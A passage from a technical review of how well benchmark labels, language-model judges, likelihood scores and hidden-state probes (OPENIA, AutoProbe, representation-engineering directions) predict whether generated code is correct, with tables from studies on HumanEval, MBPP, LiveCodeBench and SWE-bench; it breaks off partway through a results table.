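The evaluation group METR (2026) found far fewer false fails than OpenAI did. Maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem. The sample was small, and the two groups measured different things. METR looked for correct fixes that had failed, while OpenAI looked for tests that could fail a correct fix.

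OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Many of these would fail correct programs, but human reviewers also judged that the tests check too little in 9.4% of all tasks. VentureBeat reported on an audit by the company Datacurve, which used a language model to judge programs for 30 of the tasks. Compared with the model's judgments, the tests passed wrong programs 8.5% of the time and failed correct ones 24% of the time.

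A program can also behave correctly and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the project. METR had four maintainers review 296 changes written by AI models. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. The adjustment was substantial, because the same maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes they reviewed, all of which the projects had already merged. Some of the rejected AI changes were false passes, because they did not fix the bug or broke other code, while others were just badly written.

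FrontierCode labels programs by the maintainers' standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, had maintainers define "blockers", faults that would stop them from merging a change. Any change with a blocker scores zero. To reduce false fails, a language model adapts some of the tests to each submission's function names and error messages. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 hit a blocker even though its program printed exactly the right text. The program sent the first line of a long warning through a new logging function, as the task required, but printed the remaining lines directly.

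Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 43% more blocking criteria, some of which cover requirements that the prompt only implies, such as fixing the same bug in a neighbouring piece of code. The best score at its release was 45.5%. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged, and the audits that led to these differences often found subtle errors in the merged code. Such labels are useful for judging a coding assistant but less suitable for probing, because they combine behaviour with style and scope. A probe could predict them well without separating working code from broken code.

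### How wrong labels affect a probe's score

Label errors lower the measured performance of even a perfect judge. A judge that identified exactly the 125 correct programs among GPT-4's 164 HumanEval programs would still disagree with the original labels on the 20 false passes. Its measured accuracy would be 144 out of 164, or 88%, and its pooled AUROC would be 0.93.

If the errors are random, so that they depend only on whether a program is really correct, the effect on AUROC follows a simple formula. Let a be the share of passing labels that are right and b the share of failing labels that are right. Then

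measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

At the error rates from the SWE-bench Pro audit, 76 of 100 correct programs and 8.5 of 100 wrong ones would pass. Then a, the share of passing programs that are correct, is 0.90, and b, the share of failing programs that are wrong, is 0.79. A perfect judge would have a measured AUROC of 0.85, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured one of 0.71. Random errors therefore make probes look worse than they are, but they don't change which of two probes scores higher, apart from chance variation. They also do little harm to training, because the difference between the average hidden states of passing and failing programs is a + b − 1 times the difference between those of correct and wrong programs, and has the same direction.

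Errors that depend on the problem are different, because a probe can learn to predict them. Suppose a dataset has ten problems, each with five correct and five wrong programs, and ten of the correct programs are labelled as failing. These ten could be one from each problem, or all the correct programs for two problems with broken tests. The table compares a perfect judge of correctness with a score that ignores the code and gives a low value to every program for a problem with broken tests.

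| Where the ten false fails are | Score | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each problem | Perfect judge | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| One in each problem | Broken-test detector | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All in two problems | Perfect judge | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| All in two problems | Broken-test detector | 0.67 | 0.50 |

If the errors are concentrated in two problems, the detector gets a pooled AUROC of 0.67 without any information about the programs. A real probe could similarly raise its pooled AUROC by detecting vague problem statements. Within-problem AUROC avoids this, because a problem whose programs all fail has no pairs to compare.

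It doesn't help when the error depends on a feature of the program. Only better tests can fix errors like that. In the binary conversion example, suppose a model writes ten correct programs. Four expect a number and pass, and six expect text and fail. A perfect judge gives all ten the same score, so its AUROC within this problem is 0.5, while a probe that detects only whether a program expects a number gets 1.0.

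### Benchmarks in the training data

A model may also have seen the benchmark during training. The task in HumanEval/47 is to find the median of a list, and the problem statement gives the median of [-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20] as 15, when it is actually 8. Koohestani and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 for this median in December 2023 and got 15, which suggests that the model was repeating the benchmark instead of calculating.

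Newer models can recall whole solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench Verified, varying its approach over 15 turns. Given little more than a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the human fix, including the exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. These examples show that the models had memorized the solutions, but not how often they rely on them in ordinary use, because the questions were designed to draw them out.

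For probing, the risk is greatest when the passing candidate is the reference solution and the failing ones are newly generated by a model. The probed model may have been trained on many copies of the reference solution and none of the others. If its hidden states reflect how familiar a program is, a probe trained on such pairs could score well by detecting familiarity rather than correctness. Comparing candidates within a problem doesn't remove this difference, since every problem has one familiar program and several unfamiliar ones.

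The models rarely ranked the reference solution first by token probability on the four-choice BigCodeBench set. This is evidence against strong memorisation there, because a model should assign high probability to a program it has memorised. Sampling every candidate from the probed model reduces the risk from memorisation but doesn't eliminate it, because the model may reproduce a memorised solution, and such programs are more likely to pass. Recent problems, such as the newest in LiveCodeBench, are safer.

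## Asking models whether a program is correct

The most direct way to test whether a model can tell passing programs from failing ones is to look at its outputs. This works even for models whose hidden states are not public, and it sets the baseline that a probe has to beat. Three common output measures are length-normalised likelihood, stated confidence and P(True).

Length-normalised likelihood uses the probability that the model assigns to each token of a program, given the problem and the tokens before it. For a program of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

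(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Without the division by n, long programs would almost always score lower than short ones. A 20-token program whose tokens each have probability 0.95 has a total probability of 0.36. A 60-token program whose tokens each have probability 0.97 has a total of only 0.16, even though each token is more probable. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) average over tokens for this reason in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

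Stated confidence is the number, such as 80% or 4 out of 5, that a model writes when asked how likely a program is to be correct.

To measure P(True), a prompt shows the model a problem and a program, asks whether the program is correct, and offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to (A) as its next token, not the probability that it assigns to the program. A "Yes" or "No" question works the same way. The model's True or False verdict is less informative than P(True), because values of 0.51 and 0.99 both lead to the answer "True".

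Any of these scores can be well calibrated but poor at separating passing programs from failing ones, or the reverse. AUROC measures only the separation. A score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the programs that get 0.8 pass. A model that gives every program the benchmark's average pass rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate the programs at all.

### P(True) on HumanEval

Kadavath and colleagues tested models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Each model wrote solutions to HumanEval problems at temperature 1 and then gave P(True) for its own solutions. When the prompt included no example judgements from the benchmark, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding 20 examples mostly fixed the calibration but improved AUROC only slightly. Solutions with a P(True) above 0.5 passed more often than solutions in general, and this advantage grew with model size. The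 models also judged better if the prompt showed several of their solutions to the same problem, though this helped less with code than with short factual answers.

These comparisons mix solutions to different problems, so the models may only have recognised which problems were hard.

Likelihood was also somewhat predictive of whether a model could solve a problem. The largest model rarely solved problems on which its temperature-0 solution had a low average likelihood. The variety among 200 solutions to one problem was a less reliable guide, and became even less reliable as models grew, because larger models produced many different correct programs.

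Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict the probability that they would solve a problem, without seeing a proposed solution. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". On Python functions from GitHub, the largest model's AUROC was 0.687 after training on trivia questions alone and 0.881 when training also covered arithmetic, story completion and other Python functions. Each problem counts once in this test, so AUROC measures how well the model ranks problems, not programs.

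### Counterfeit programs

Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, compared programs for the same problem and chose failing ones that were at least somewhat plausible. They sampled programs from CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder at temperature 0.6 and kept the incorrect ones that passed a weak check, which they called counterfeits. The rule depended on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Correct | Counterfeit |
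|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Passes all original tests and at least 95% of the EvalPlus tests | Incorrect, but passes over 10% of the EvalPlus tests |
| LeetCode (130 interview problems) | Accepted | Finishes in time without crashing, but gives a wrong answer |
| ODEX (479 tasks that use Python libraries) | Passes the tests | Incorrect, but valid Python of under 500 characters |

The 95% threshold makes up for tests that are too strict. When Gu and colleagues inspected programs by hand, they found that EvalPlus sometimes rejected good solutions over details such as floating-point precision.

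In one example, the task is to check whether any two strings in a list have the same length. The counterfeit loops over `zip(s, s)`, which pairs each string with itself, so it returns True for every non-empty list. A programmer would spot this bug quickly, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the same is true of many counterfeits.

The 12 datasets contain 360 to 1,190 programs each. Each dataset has five correct programs and five counterfeits per problem, all from one model. Problems with too few programs of either kind are left out, so the HumanEval set from CodeLlama 34B covers 85 of the 164 problems. Because each problem has equal numbers of both kinds, a judge that considers only the problem scores exactly 50%.

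CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict for about 60% of the programs, and GPT-4 for about 80%. All but GPT-4 were biased towards calling counterfeits correct. The models explained their thinking before answering, and the open models' verdicts were majority votes over ten responses. The open models did slightly worse in most settings when asked for an immediate verdict.

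Contrary to expectations, models were no better at judging programs for problems they usually solved, and they judged their own programs about as well as other models' programs. On ODEX, for instance, Gu and colleagues report that CodeLlama 34B scored 58% on its own programs and 56% to 61% on the other models' programs.

In a second test, models had to predict what a program would return for a given input without seeing the problem statement. They did much worse when the program's output was wrong for the task than when it was right, and they often predicted what a correct program would have returned. For example, the function `correct_bracketing` starts by returning False if the text contains a closing bracket, so it returns False for "()". GPT-4 argued that the condition did not apply because the closing bracket came after an opening one, which fits the function's purpose but not its code.

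In the third test, Gu and colleagues told the model that a program had failed, but not on which input, and asked it to repair the program. They compared the success rate with that of writing a new program. Repair was usually less useful than starting again. It did better on only 14 of 82 HumanEval problems for CodeLlama 34B, and on 5 of 46 LeetCode problems for DeepSeek-Coder 33B. Its best result was with DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, where it did better on 35 of 81 problems.

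### Newer models as judges

Models that have learned to reason at length before answering do much better. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, tested 26 models as judges on 5,352 pairs built from LiveCodeBench. In 2,103 of the pairs, the judge sees a problem with one passing and one failing program and has to pick the passing one. The others ask it to choose between two repairs or two unit tests. The programs came from strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, whose mistakes tend to be subtle. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and guessing scores 50%. Some of the results were:

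| Judge | Trained to reason at length | Accuracy on program pairs | Average over all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 79.2% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 76.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | No | 58.9% | 57.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3% | 59.1% |
| Self-Taught-70B | No | 57.4% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 53.2% | 54.8% |

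Qwen3-8B beat Self-Taught-70B, a model almost nine times its size that Meta had trained specifically as a judge. The difference seems to come from training for long reasoning, although the reasoning models are also mostly newer. Reasoning before the answer can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt told general-purpose models with and without that training to write their own solution first and then compare. All of the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models probably score higher.

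Jiang and colleagues also report scores for easy, medium and hard pairs. They defined difficulty by how many of the best judges got a pair right, so the hard pairs are ones that had already misled strong models. Many judges score below 50% on the hard pairs, but this doesn't mean that they are worse than guessing in general.

Accuracy varied greatly with the model that wrote the programs. When Jiang and colleagues showed only the code, QwQ-32B was right on 88% of the pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but on 61% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two sets cover different problems, however, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's are probably harder. Gu and colleagues had found that stronger models' counterfeits were no harder to judge, but the strongest model they took counterfeits from was DeepSeek-Coder 33B.

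Scoring one program at a time worked less well than comparing two. Jiang and colleagues had models rate each program from 1 to 5, a form of stated confidence, and about half of the pairs ended in ties. QwQ-32B rated the passing program higher in 46.1% of pairs and lower in 7.3%. With half credit for ties, as in AUROC, it scores 69.4%, compared with 76.9% when it compared the programs directly. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scores 44.8% from ratings and 67.1% from direct comparison. A model can therefore fail to distinguish two programs when it rates them separately but succeed when it sees both.

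Judges also respond to things that don't affect whether a program works. Swapping the order of the two programs changed accuracy by up to 14%. The published version of *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that every judge was sensitive to variable names and misleading comments. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that asking for test cases before the score does not solve such problems.

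Misleading text also affects how well models predict a program's output. *CodeCrash*, a set of 1,279 output-prediction questions, adds misleading text to programs or changes their structure. These changes lowered the performance of 17 models by 23.2% on average, and by 13.8% when the models reasoned step by step first. Reasoning reduced but did not eliminate the reliance on surface text that Gu and colleagues had seen in GPT-4.

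### Judging the output instead of the code

Tambon and Papadakis tested whether a model judges a program's correctness better without seeing the code. In their method, a model reads the problem and proposes inputs, a script runs the program on them, and the model decides whether each output fits the problem statement. The program counts as correct if the share of approved outputs reaches a threshold. For comparison, the same models read both the problem and the code, reasoned step by step and gave a verdict.

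They report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect verdicts. For a judge that errs equally often on equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs, accuracy is (1 + MCC)/2. The results with a threshold of 0.8 were:

| Programs | Judge | MCC, reading the code | MCC, seeing only inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.612 | 0.661 |
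| LiveCodeBench | Devstral-Small-24B | 0.463 | 0.508 |
| LiveCodeBench | Olmo 3.1 Instruct | 0.464 | 0.606 |
| CoCoClaNeL | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.186 | 0.246 |
| CoCoClaNeL | Devstral-Small-24B | 0.212 | 0.261 |
| CoCoClaNeL | Olmo 3.1 Instruct | 0.332 | 0.431 |

When Qwen3-Coder reads the code, the formula gives an accuracy of about 81% on LiveCodeBench but only 59% on CoCoClaNeL. A small, older model wrote the LiveCodeBench programs, while people wrote the CoCoClaNeL programs for contests, often with uninformative variable names. The same model can therefore seem competent or nearly useless as a judge, depending on who wrote the programs.

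Verdicts from reading the code also varied between runs. On CoCoClaNeL, Qwen3-Coder labeled about 102 programs correct in at least one of three runs. Only 33 of these were in fact correct and labeled correct in all three runs.

A program's code can mislead a model judging whether the program is correct. In one coin game, Alice moves first and should win, but the program prints "Bob". The model accepted this answer when it was given the code and followed its logic, but detected that the answer contradicted the rules when it was given only the input and output.

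The method used about 20,000 tokens per LiveCodeBench problem, compared with just over 1,000 for a direct verdict. Tambon and Papadakis chose its threshold using the same data they report results on. The method also discards inputs that crash the program, because the inputs themselves might be invalid. One program recursed endlessly whenever x was greater than y, but the method dropped those inputs and approved the program based on the rest.

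### Overconfident failures

Likelihood has not improved as a measure of correctness the way verdicts have. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote one program per problem, and the researchers computed 17 measures of uncertainty for each program. These included likelihood, the variety among up to ten samples, and a language model's estimate of whether the program would pass. On HumanEval and MBPP with the EvalPlus tests, the best measure for each model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696. Likelihood alone ranged from 0.517 to 0.670, and the language model's estimate from 0.507 to 0.631.

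With only one program per problem, even these modest scores may reflect how hard the problem is rather than whether the program is correct. One result, for CodeLlama on HumanEval, suggests this. The model's uncertainty about the next token at the end of the prompt, before it had written any code, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.70, and none of the 17 measures that used the program did better.

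The average probability of a token was almost the same in passing and failing programs. For CodeLlama on HumanEval, it was 0.962 in passing programs and 0.956 in failing ones. Even the least certain tenth of the tokens did not reliably distinguish failing programs from passing ones. On BigCodeBench, the average was higher in failing programs than in passing ones, at 0.956 against 0.943 for CodeLlama and 0.920 against 0.897 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

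A tool could sometimes raise its pass rate by accepting only the programs a model was most confident in. Keeping the top quarter of Qwen2.5-Coder's MBPP programs by confidence raised the pass rate from 65.9% to 80.0%. On BigCodeBench, however, no programs in the top tenth passed for either CodeLlama or Qwen2.5-Coder, although a random tenth would have included about eight or nine passing programs. Qwen2.5-Coder's overall pass rate there was only 8.2%, compared with 20.6% for DeepSeek-Coder, even though the two models match on the other two benchmarks. Many of Qwen2.5-Coder's failures may therefore have had a common cause, such as incomplete or badly formatted answers that are easy to predict token by token.

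Rathnasuriya and Yang tried several remedies:

- **Recalibration** fits a curve that turns token confidence into a probability of passing. For CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, it cut the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, from 0.856 to 0.061. But predicting the overall pass rate of 6.6% for every program gives the same 0.061, so the adjusted scores hardly distinguished one program from another.
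- **Instruction tuning**, which trains a model to follow requests, raised OpenCoder's average confidence in failing MBPP programs from 0.869 to 0.922, with no clear change in AUROC. DeepSeek-Coder's AUROC rose from 0.439 to 0.565, which is still close to chance.
- **Permission to decline** did not work reliably. The prompt told the model to answer only if it was more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". For a task about the difference of two squares, OpenCoder still wrote a program that checked for a sum of two squares.

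Likelihood is a weak indicator of correctness because a model learns to predict text, and a common mistake, such as the one in HumanEval/121, is predictable.

### Missing knowledge or missing expression

A model that gives a wrong verdict may have no information about whether the program works, or it may have that information in its hidden states without using it in its answer. Both cases produce the same output, so the scores in this section cannot distinguish them.

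Changing the question helps only a little in finding out what a model knows about correctness. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B could often pick the better of two programs that it did not rate differently when it saw each one alone, which suggests that the ratings left something out. But seeing the second program also gives the model new information, as does seeing the program's output, which Tambon and Papadakis showed it. Long reasoning is also ambiguous, because a model can trace an example and work out something it had not represented when it finished reading the code.

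Even a correct verdict may not show that the model understood the program. If accuracy changes when comments or variable names change, some of the correct verdicts probably depended on them.

In a first look inside the models, Rathnasuriya and Yang measured how many directions the hidden states of a program's tokens spread over, using CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval. In many middle and later layers, failing programs spread over more directions than passing ones, even though token confidence barely differed. Failing programs were also longer, which could explain this, since more tokens can cover more directions. Ribeiro et al. and Campos et al. use a stronger test, comparing a probe with the model's own outputs on the same programs.

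## Predicting correctness from hidden states after the code is written

After a model has written a program, its hidden states can reflect both the whole problem and the whole answer. Some researchers have predicted correctness from these states by training a classifier on thousands of labelled programs. Others have computed a single correctness direction from a few dozen pairs of correct and incorrect programs.

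### Trained classifiers: OPENIA and AutoProbe

OPENIA, the method in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, uses one hidden state per program, taken from the last layer at the last token of the model's response. A small neural network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, uses this state to predict whether the program passes or fails.

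The researchers had five open models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters write ten programs per problem. In one test, they trained the classifier on a model's MBPP programs and tested it on the same model's HumanEval programs. In another, they split the problems within a single benchmark, using 90% for training and validation and 10% for testing. They also ran a test on DevEval's project-based tasks.

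They compared OPENIA with four alternatives:

- the verdict of the model that wrote the program
- the verdict of o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI
- LLM-Check, which looks for signs of error in hidden states, attention and token probabilities without any training on labelled examples
- classifiers of the same size that read the finished program through CodeBERT or CodeT5+, two smaller models that turn code into vectors

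OPENIA always reads the same position, but the most informative position differs between models. In OPENIA's own experiments, the best results on short standalone problems came from layer 28 for Magicoder, layer 16 for CodeLlama and layer 20 for DeepSeek-Coder. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces AutoProbe, which learns which states to use.

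AutoProbe starts with four tokens: the first and last tokens of the response, and the first and last tokens of the code inside it. It records their states at regularly spaced layers. With every fourth layer of a 32-layer model, for example, that makes 8 × 4 = 32 states. Each state hᵢ gets a weight

αᵢ = exp(w · hᵢ) / (exp(w · h₁) + … + exp(w · hₙ))

where w is a learned vector. The weights add up to 1, and a state gets a large weight if it lies far along w. AutoProbe multiplies each state by its weight and combines the results into one vector, for instance by keeping the largest value in each position. A classifier of the same size as OPENIA's then makes the prediction. Training adjusts w and the classifier together.

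Vu and colleagues give an example of an error that a fixed position can miss. Three models wrote almost the same faulty function for one MBPP problem. It checked whether a number is the sum of two squares, but the task asked about the difference. OPENIA caught the error only in CodeLlama's version, while AutoProbe caught it in all three. CodeLlama's response ended with a warning that the function might need additional checks, while the other two ended by explaining how the function worked. OPENIA's one correct prediction may therefore have come from the warning instead of the code.

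### How accurate the classifiers are

The table shows accuracy on HumanEval after training on MBPP. For comparison, the second column gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common label, calculated from the published counts of passing and failing programs.

| Model that wrote the programs | More common label for all | OPENIA | AutoProbe | o4-mini's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
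| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Magicoder 7B | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.91 |

For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and Magicoder, both classifiers were less accurate than calling every program correct, even though "pass" was also the more common label in their training data. Their scores may still have been informative, because accuracy depends on the cut-off between "pass" and "fail", and a cut-off that suits MBPP may not suit HumanEval. AUROC would distinguish uninformative scores from a poorly chosen cut-off, but neither study reports it.

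On DevEval, AutoProbe had an average accuracy of 0.82 across the six models, compared with 0.80 for OPENIA and 0.76 for o4-mini. But most DevEval programs fail, so calling every program incorrect would also average 0.82 if the test problems had the same failure rates as the full set.

OPENIA did better when the training and test problems came from the same benchmark. Its accuracy was 0.73 to 0.79, whereas always guessing the more common label would be correct for only 54% to 67% of each model's HumanEval and MBPP programs combined. It roughly matched o4-mini (0.75 to 0.86) and beat CodeT5+ (0.66 to 0.70). But the comparison with CodeT5+ favours OPENIA, because CodeT5+ received only the finished program, while the hidden states also reflect the problem statement.

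The comparison with the models' own verdicts is less informative than it looks, because a classifier can easily beat a judge that always gives the same answer. On HumanEval, the verdicts of CodeLlama 7B, CodeLlama 13B and Magicoder had accuracies of 0.61, 0.41 and 0.27, respectively. These are exactly the accuracies the models would get by calling every program incorrect (CodeLlama 7B and Magicoder) or correct (CodeLlama 13B).

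All of these scores pool programs from different problems, so a classifier can gain accuracy by recognising which problems are hard. One OPENIA result suggests this happens. The researchers had the models sort the HumanEval problems into five difficulty levels. OPENIA's F1 score was 0.75 on easy problems, 25% higher than on medium ones, and it was also higher on hard problems than on medium ones. The researchers' explanation is that the models are clearly confident on easy problems and clearly unsure on hard ones. A classifier that tracked only difficulty would show the same pattern, because most programs for easy problems pass, most for hard problems fail, and those for medium problems are mixed.

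One experiment does compare programs for the same problem. The OPENIA team had a model write several candidates and kept the one with the highest score. The share of problems solved changed as follows:

| Test | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B | Magicoder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, after training on MBPP | 75% → 77% | 60% → 61% | 74% → 76% |
| New problems from the same benchmark | 63% → 67% | 51% → 57% | 69% → 73% |
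| DevEval | 26% → 28% | 22% → 24% | 24% → 27% |

Recognising hard problems can't help with this choice, so the gains are better evidence that the states carry information about individual programs. But the gains are only 1 to 6 percentage points. On some problems no improvement is possible, because all of a model's candidates pass or all fail.

### Which parts of the method matter

Vu and colleagues varied the parts of AutoProbe one at a time, using programs that CodeGemma wrote for MBPP and testing on 10% of the problems. Removing the learned weights lowered accuracy from 0.76 to 0.70. Replacing the neural network with logistic regression barely changed accuracy (0.77), so the classifier's extra layers don't seem necessary.

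Probing more tokens did not improve the predictions. AutoProbe's F1 score with its four tokens was 9% higher than with all the tokens of the response, and 26% higher than with one random token from the middle. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, the thesis on four recent open models, reported a similar result. Its best probes used a single token from the last layer and reached an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, again pooled over problems. Networks that processed the states of every code token in order did not consistently do better.

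OPENIA's F1 score also varied with the type of failure. It was 0.86 for programs that used an undefined name, 0.82 for programs that ran but gave a wrong result, and lowest, at 0.73, for programs that tried to read past the end of a list. That last error may be harder to detect because it often depends on the input, while an undefined name is visible in the code. But only 19 programs tried to read past the end of a list, so the lower score could be due to chance.

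AutoProbe was more accurate at predicting security warnings (0.82 to 0.91) than test results on HumanEval (0.63 to 0.71). CodeT5+ also did well on security, at 0.77 to 0.86. The security labels came from two static analysers, which scan code for risky patterns without running it. A classifier can learn these patterns from the text without working out what the program does.

A classifier trained on one model's hidden states does not transfer well to another model, even if both have the same number of layers and the same hidden state size. When Vu and colleagues trained AutoProbe on DeepSeek-Coder and Magicoder and tested it on CodeLlama, its F1 score was 0.52, compared with 0.77 after training on CodeLlama itself.

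### Predicting which lines are wrong

Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, trained probes to predict which tokens and lines need to change. Unlike a prediction for the whole program, these predictions can show a programmer where to look.

The researchers had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write one program for each of 1,775 problems from HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench and RepoCod, a benchmark based on popular GitHub projects. Two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, then tried to repair each failing program with as few changes as possible, and the researchers kept the smallest repair that passed the tests. A token counts as faulty if the repair changes it or inserts something directly before it, and a line counts as faulty if it contains a faulty token. In one program, GPT-4o had written `>=` where the task called for `>`, so only that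 token was faulty.

Repairs to GPT-4o's LiveCodeBench programs were much larger, changing 46% of the tokens on average, so many of the "faulty" lines there probably belong to solutions that needed rewriting. If neither model could repair a program, the researchers compared it with the reference solution. LiveCodeBench has no reference solutions, so they dropped 401 of GPT-4o's 694 failing programs for that benchmark.

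The probe reduces each token's hidden state to 32 numbers. To score a line, it takes each number's maximum across the line's tokens and applies logistic regression to these maxima. The same probe can therefore score a token, a line or a whole program.

The hidden states came from Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, including for the programs that GPT-4o had written. The results for lines were:

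| Method | GPT-4o's programs: AUROC | Brier skill | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs: AUROC | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Agreement among several samples | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence in each line | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Probe on the 0.5B model | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Probe on the 7B model | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

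The Brier skill score compares a method's Brier score B with that of always predicting the overall share p of correct lines:

skill = 1 − B / (p(1 − p))

A perfect forecast scores 1 and the constant prediction scores 0. The table gives the values after Gros and Devanbu rescaled the probabilities to fit observed outcomes.

The small model did almost as well as the 7B model, even on programs the 7B model had written. The probe's success therefore doesn't depend on special knowledge in the model that wrote the code, because much of the information is available to any model that reads it.

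These scores pool lines from all four benchmarks, which differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-4o failed 15% of the HumanEval problems but 76% of the RepoCod ones. A probe could therefore score fairly well by detecting which benchmark a line came from.

Gros and Devanbu also trained a probe on three benchmarks, tested it on the fourth and compared the result with that benchmark's own share of correct lines. The skill score fell to between 0.00 and 0.08 for GPT-4o's programs and between 0.01 and 0.20 for Qwen's. This test is harder because the benchmark is new to the probe and because recognising the benchmark no longer helps. It is unclear how much each contributes to the drop.

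*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* tested line-level prediction on programs already known to be wrong. The probe ranked the lines of each program, and in the best setting at least one of the top three lines was faulty in 81% of programs. This result is less impressive if faulty lines are common. In the thesis's set of wrong programs from Qwen3-Coder, the repairs marked 42% of all lines as faulty. If faulty lines were spread evenly, three random lines would include at least one about 80% of the time. For gpt-oss-20b, 17% of lines were faulty, so three random lines would include at least one about 43% of the time. Prediction was much harder when the data also included correct programs.

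### Computing a correctness direction from pairs

Ribeiro and colleagues used a method that needs far less data. They adapted it from representation engineering, which looks for directions in hidden states that correspond to concepts such as truthfulness. The steps are:

1. **Write the prompts.** Each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect program for the same task. The prompts contain the task and the code, but no label.
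2. **Record the last token.** The model reads each prompt without writing anything, and the researchers save the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
3. **Subtract.** For each pair and layer, they subtract one program's state from the other's to get a difference vector.
4. **Centre.** They compute the average difference vector and subtract it from each one.
5. **Find the first principal component.** This is the direction along which the centred vectors vary most.
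6. **Choose the sign.** A principal component has no preferred end, so they check whether the correct programs mostly score high or low along it and reverse it if they score low.
7. **Choose the layer.** Each layer now has its own direction. They keep the one that best separates correct from incorrect programs in a separate set of validation pairs.
8. **Score new programs.** The prompt now asks the model to consider "the amount of correctness" in the code. The score is the dot product of the last token's hidden state and the chosen direction.

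The method ranks candidates by score and chooses the highest. The score has no built-in cut-off between correct and incorrect. Finding a direction and choosing the layer takes less than four seconds on average.

The order of subtraction in step 3 matters because of the centring in step 4. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, the first of which reflected correctness, and the differences between correct and incorrect programs in four pairs were

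(4, 1), (4, −1), (4, 1), (4, −1)

The average is (4, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first principal component points along the second number and misses correctness entirely. If the order of subtraction is reversed in the last two pairs, the differences become

(4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, −1), (−4, 1)

Their average is (0, 0), so centring changes nothing, and the first principal component points along the first number. The method therefore works best if the order varies from pair to pair. If the order is fixed, the method can find correctness only if the size of the difference varies a lot between pairs.

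Even with a varied order, the method finds whatever differs most between the two programs in a pair, which may be length or style instead of correctness.

### Picking the correct program from four

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the direction on their four-choice sets using Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeLlama-7B and OpenCoder-8B. In the tables, "same benchmark" means the pairs came from other problems in the benchmark being tested, and "synthetic" means they came from the tasks written by a Llama model.

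Selection accuracy on BigCodeBench was:

| Model | Likelihood | Stated confidence | True or False | Direction: same benchmark | Direction: MBPP+ | Direction: synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 5.7% | 28.9% | 23.7% | 51.1% | 47.8% | 33.0% |
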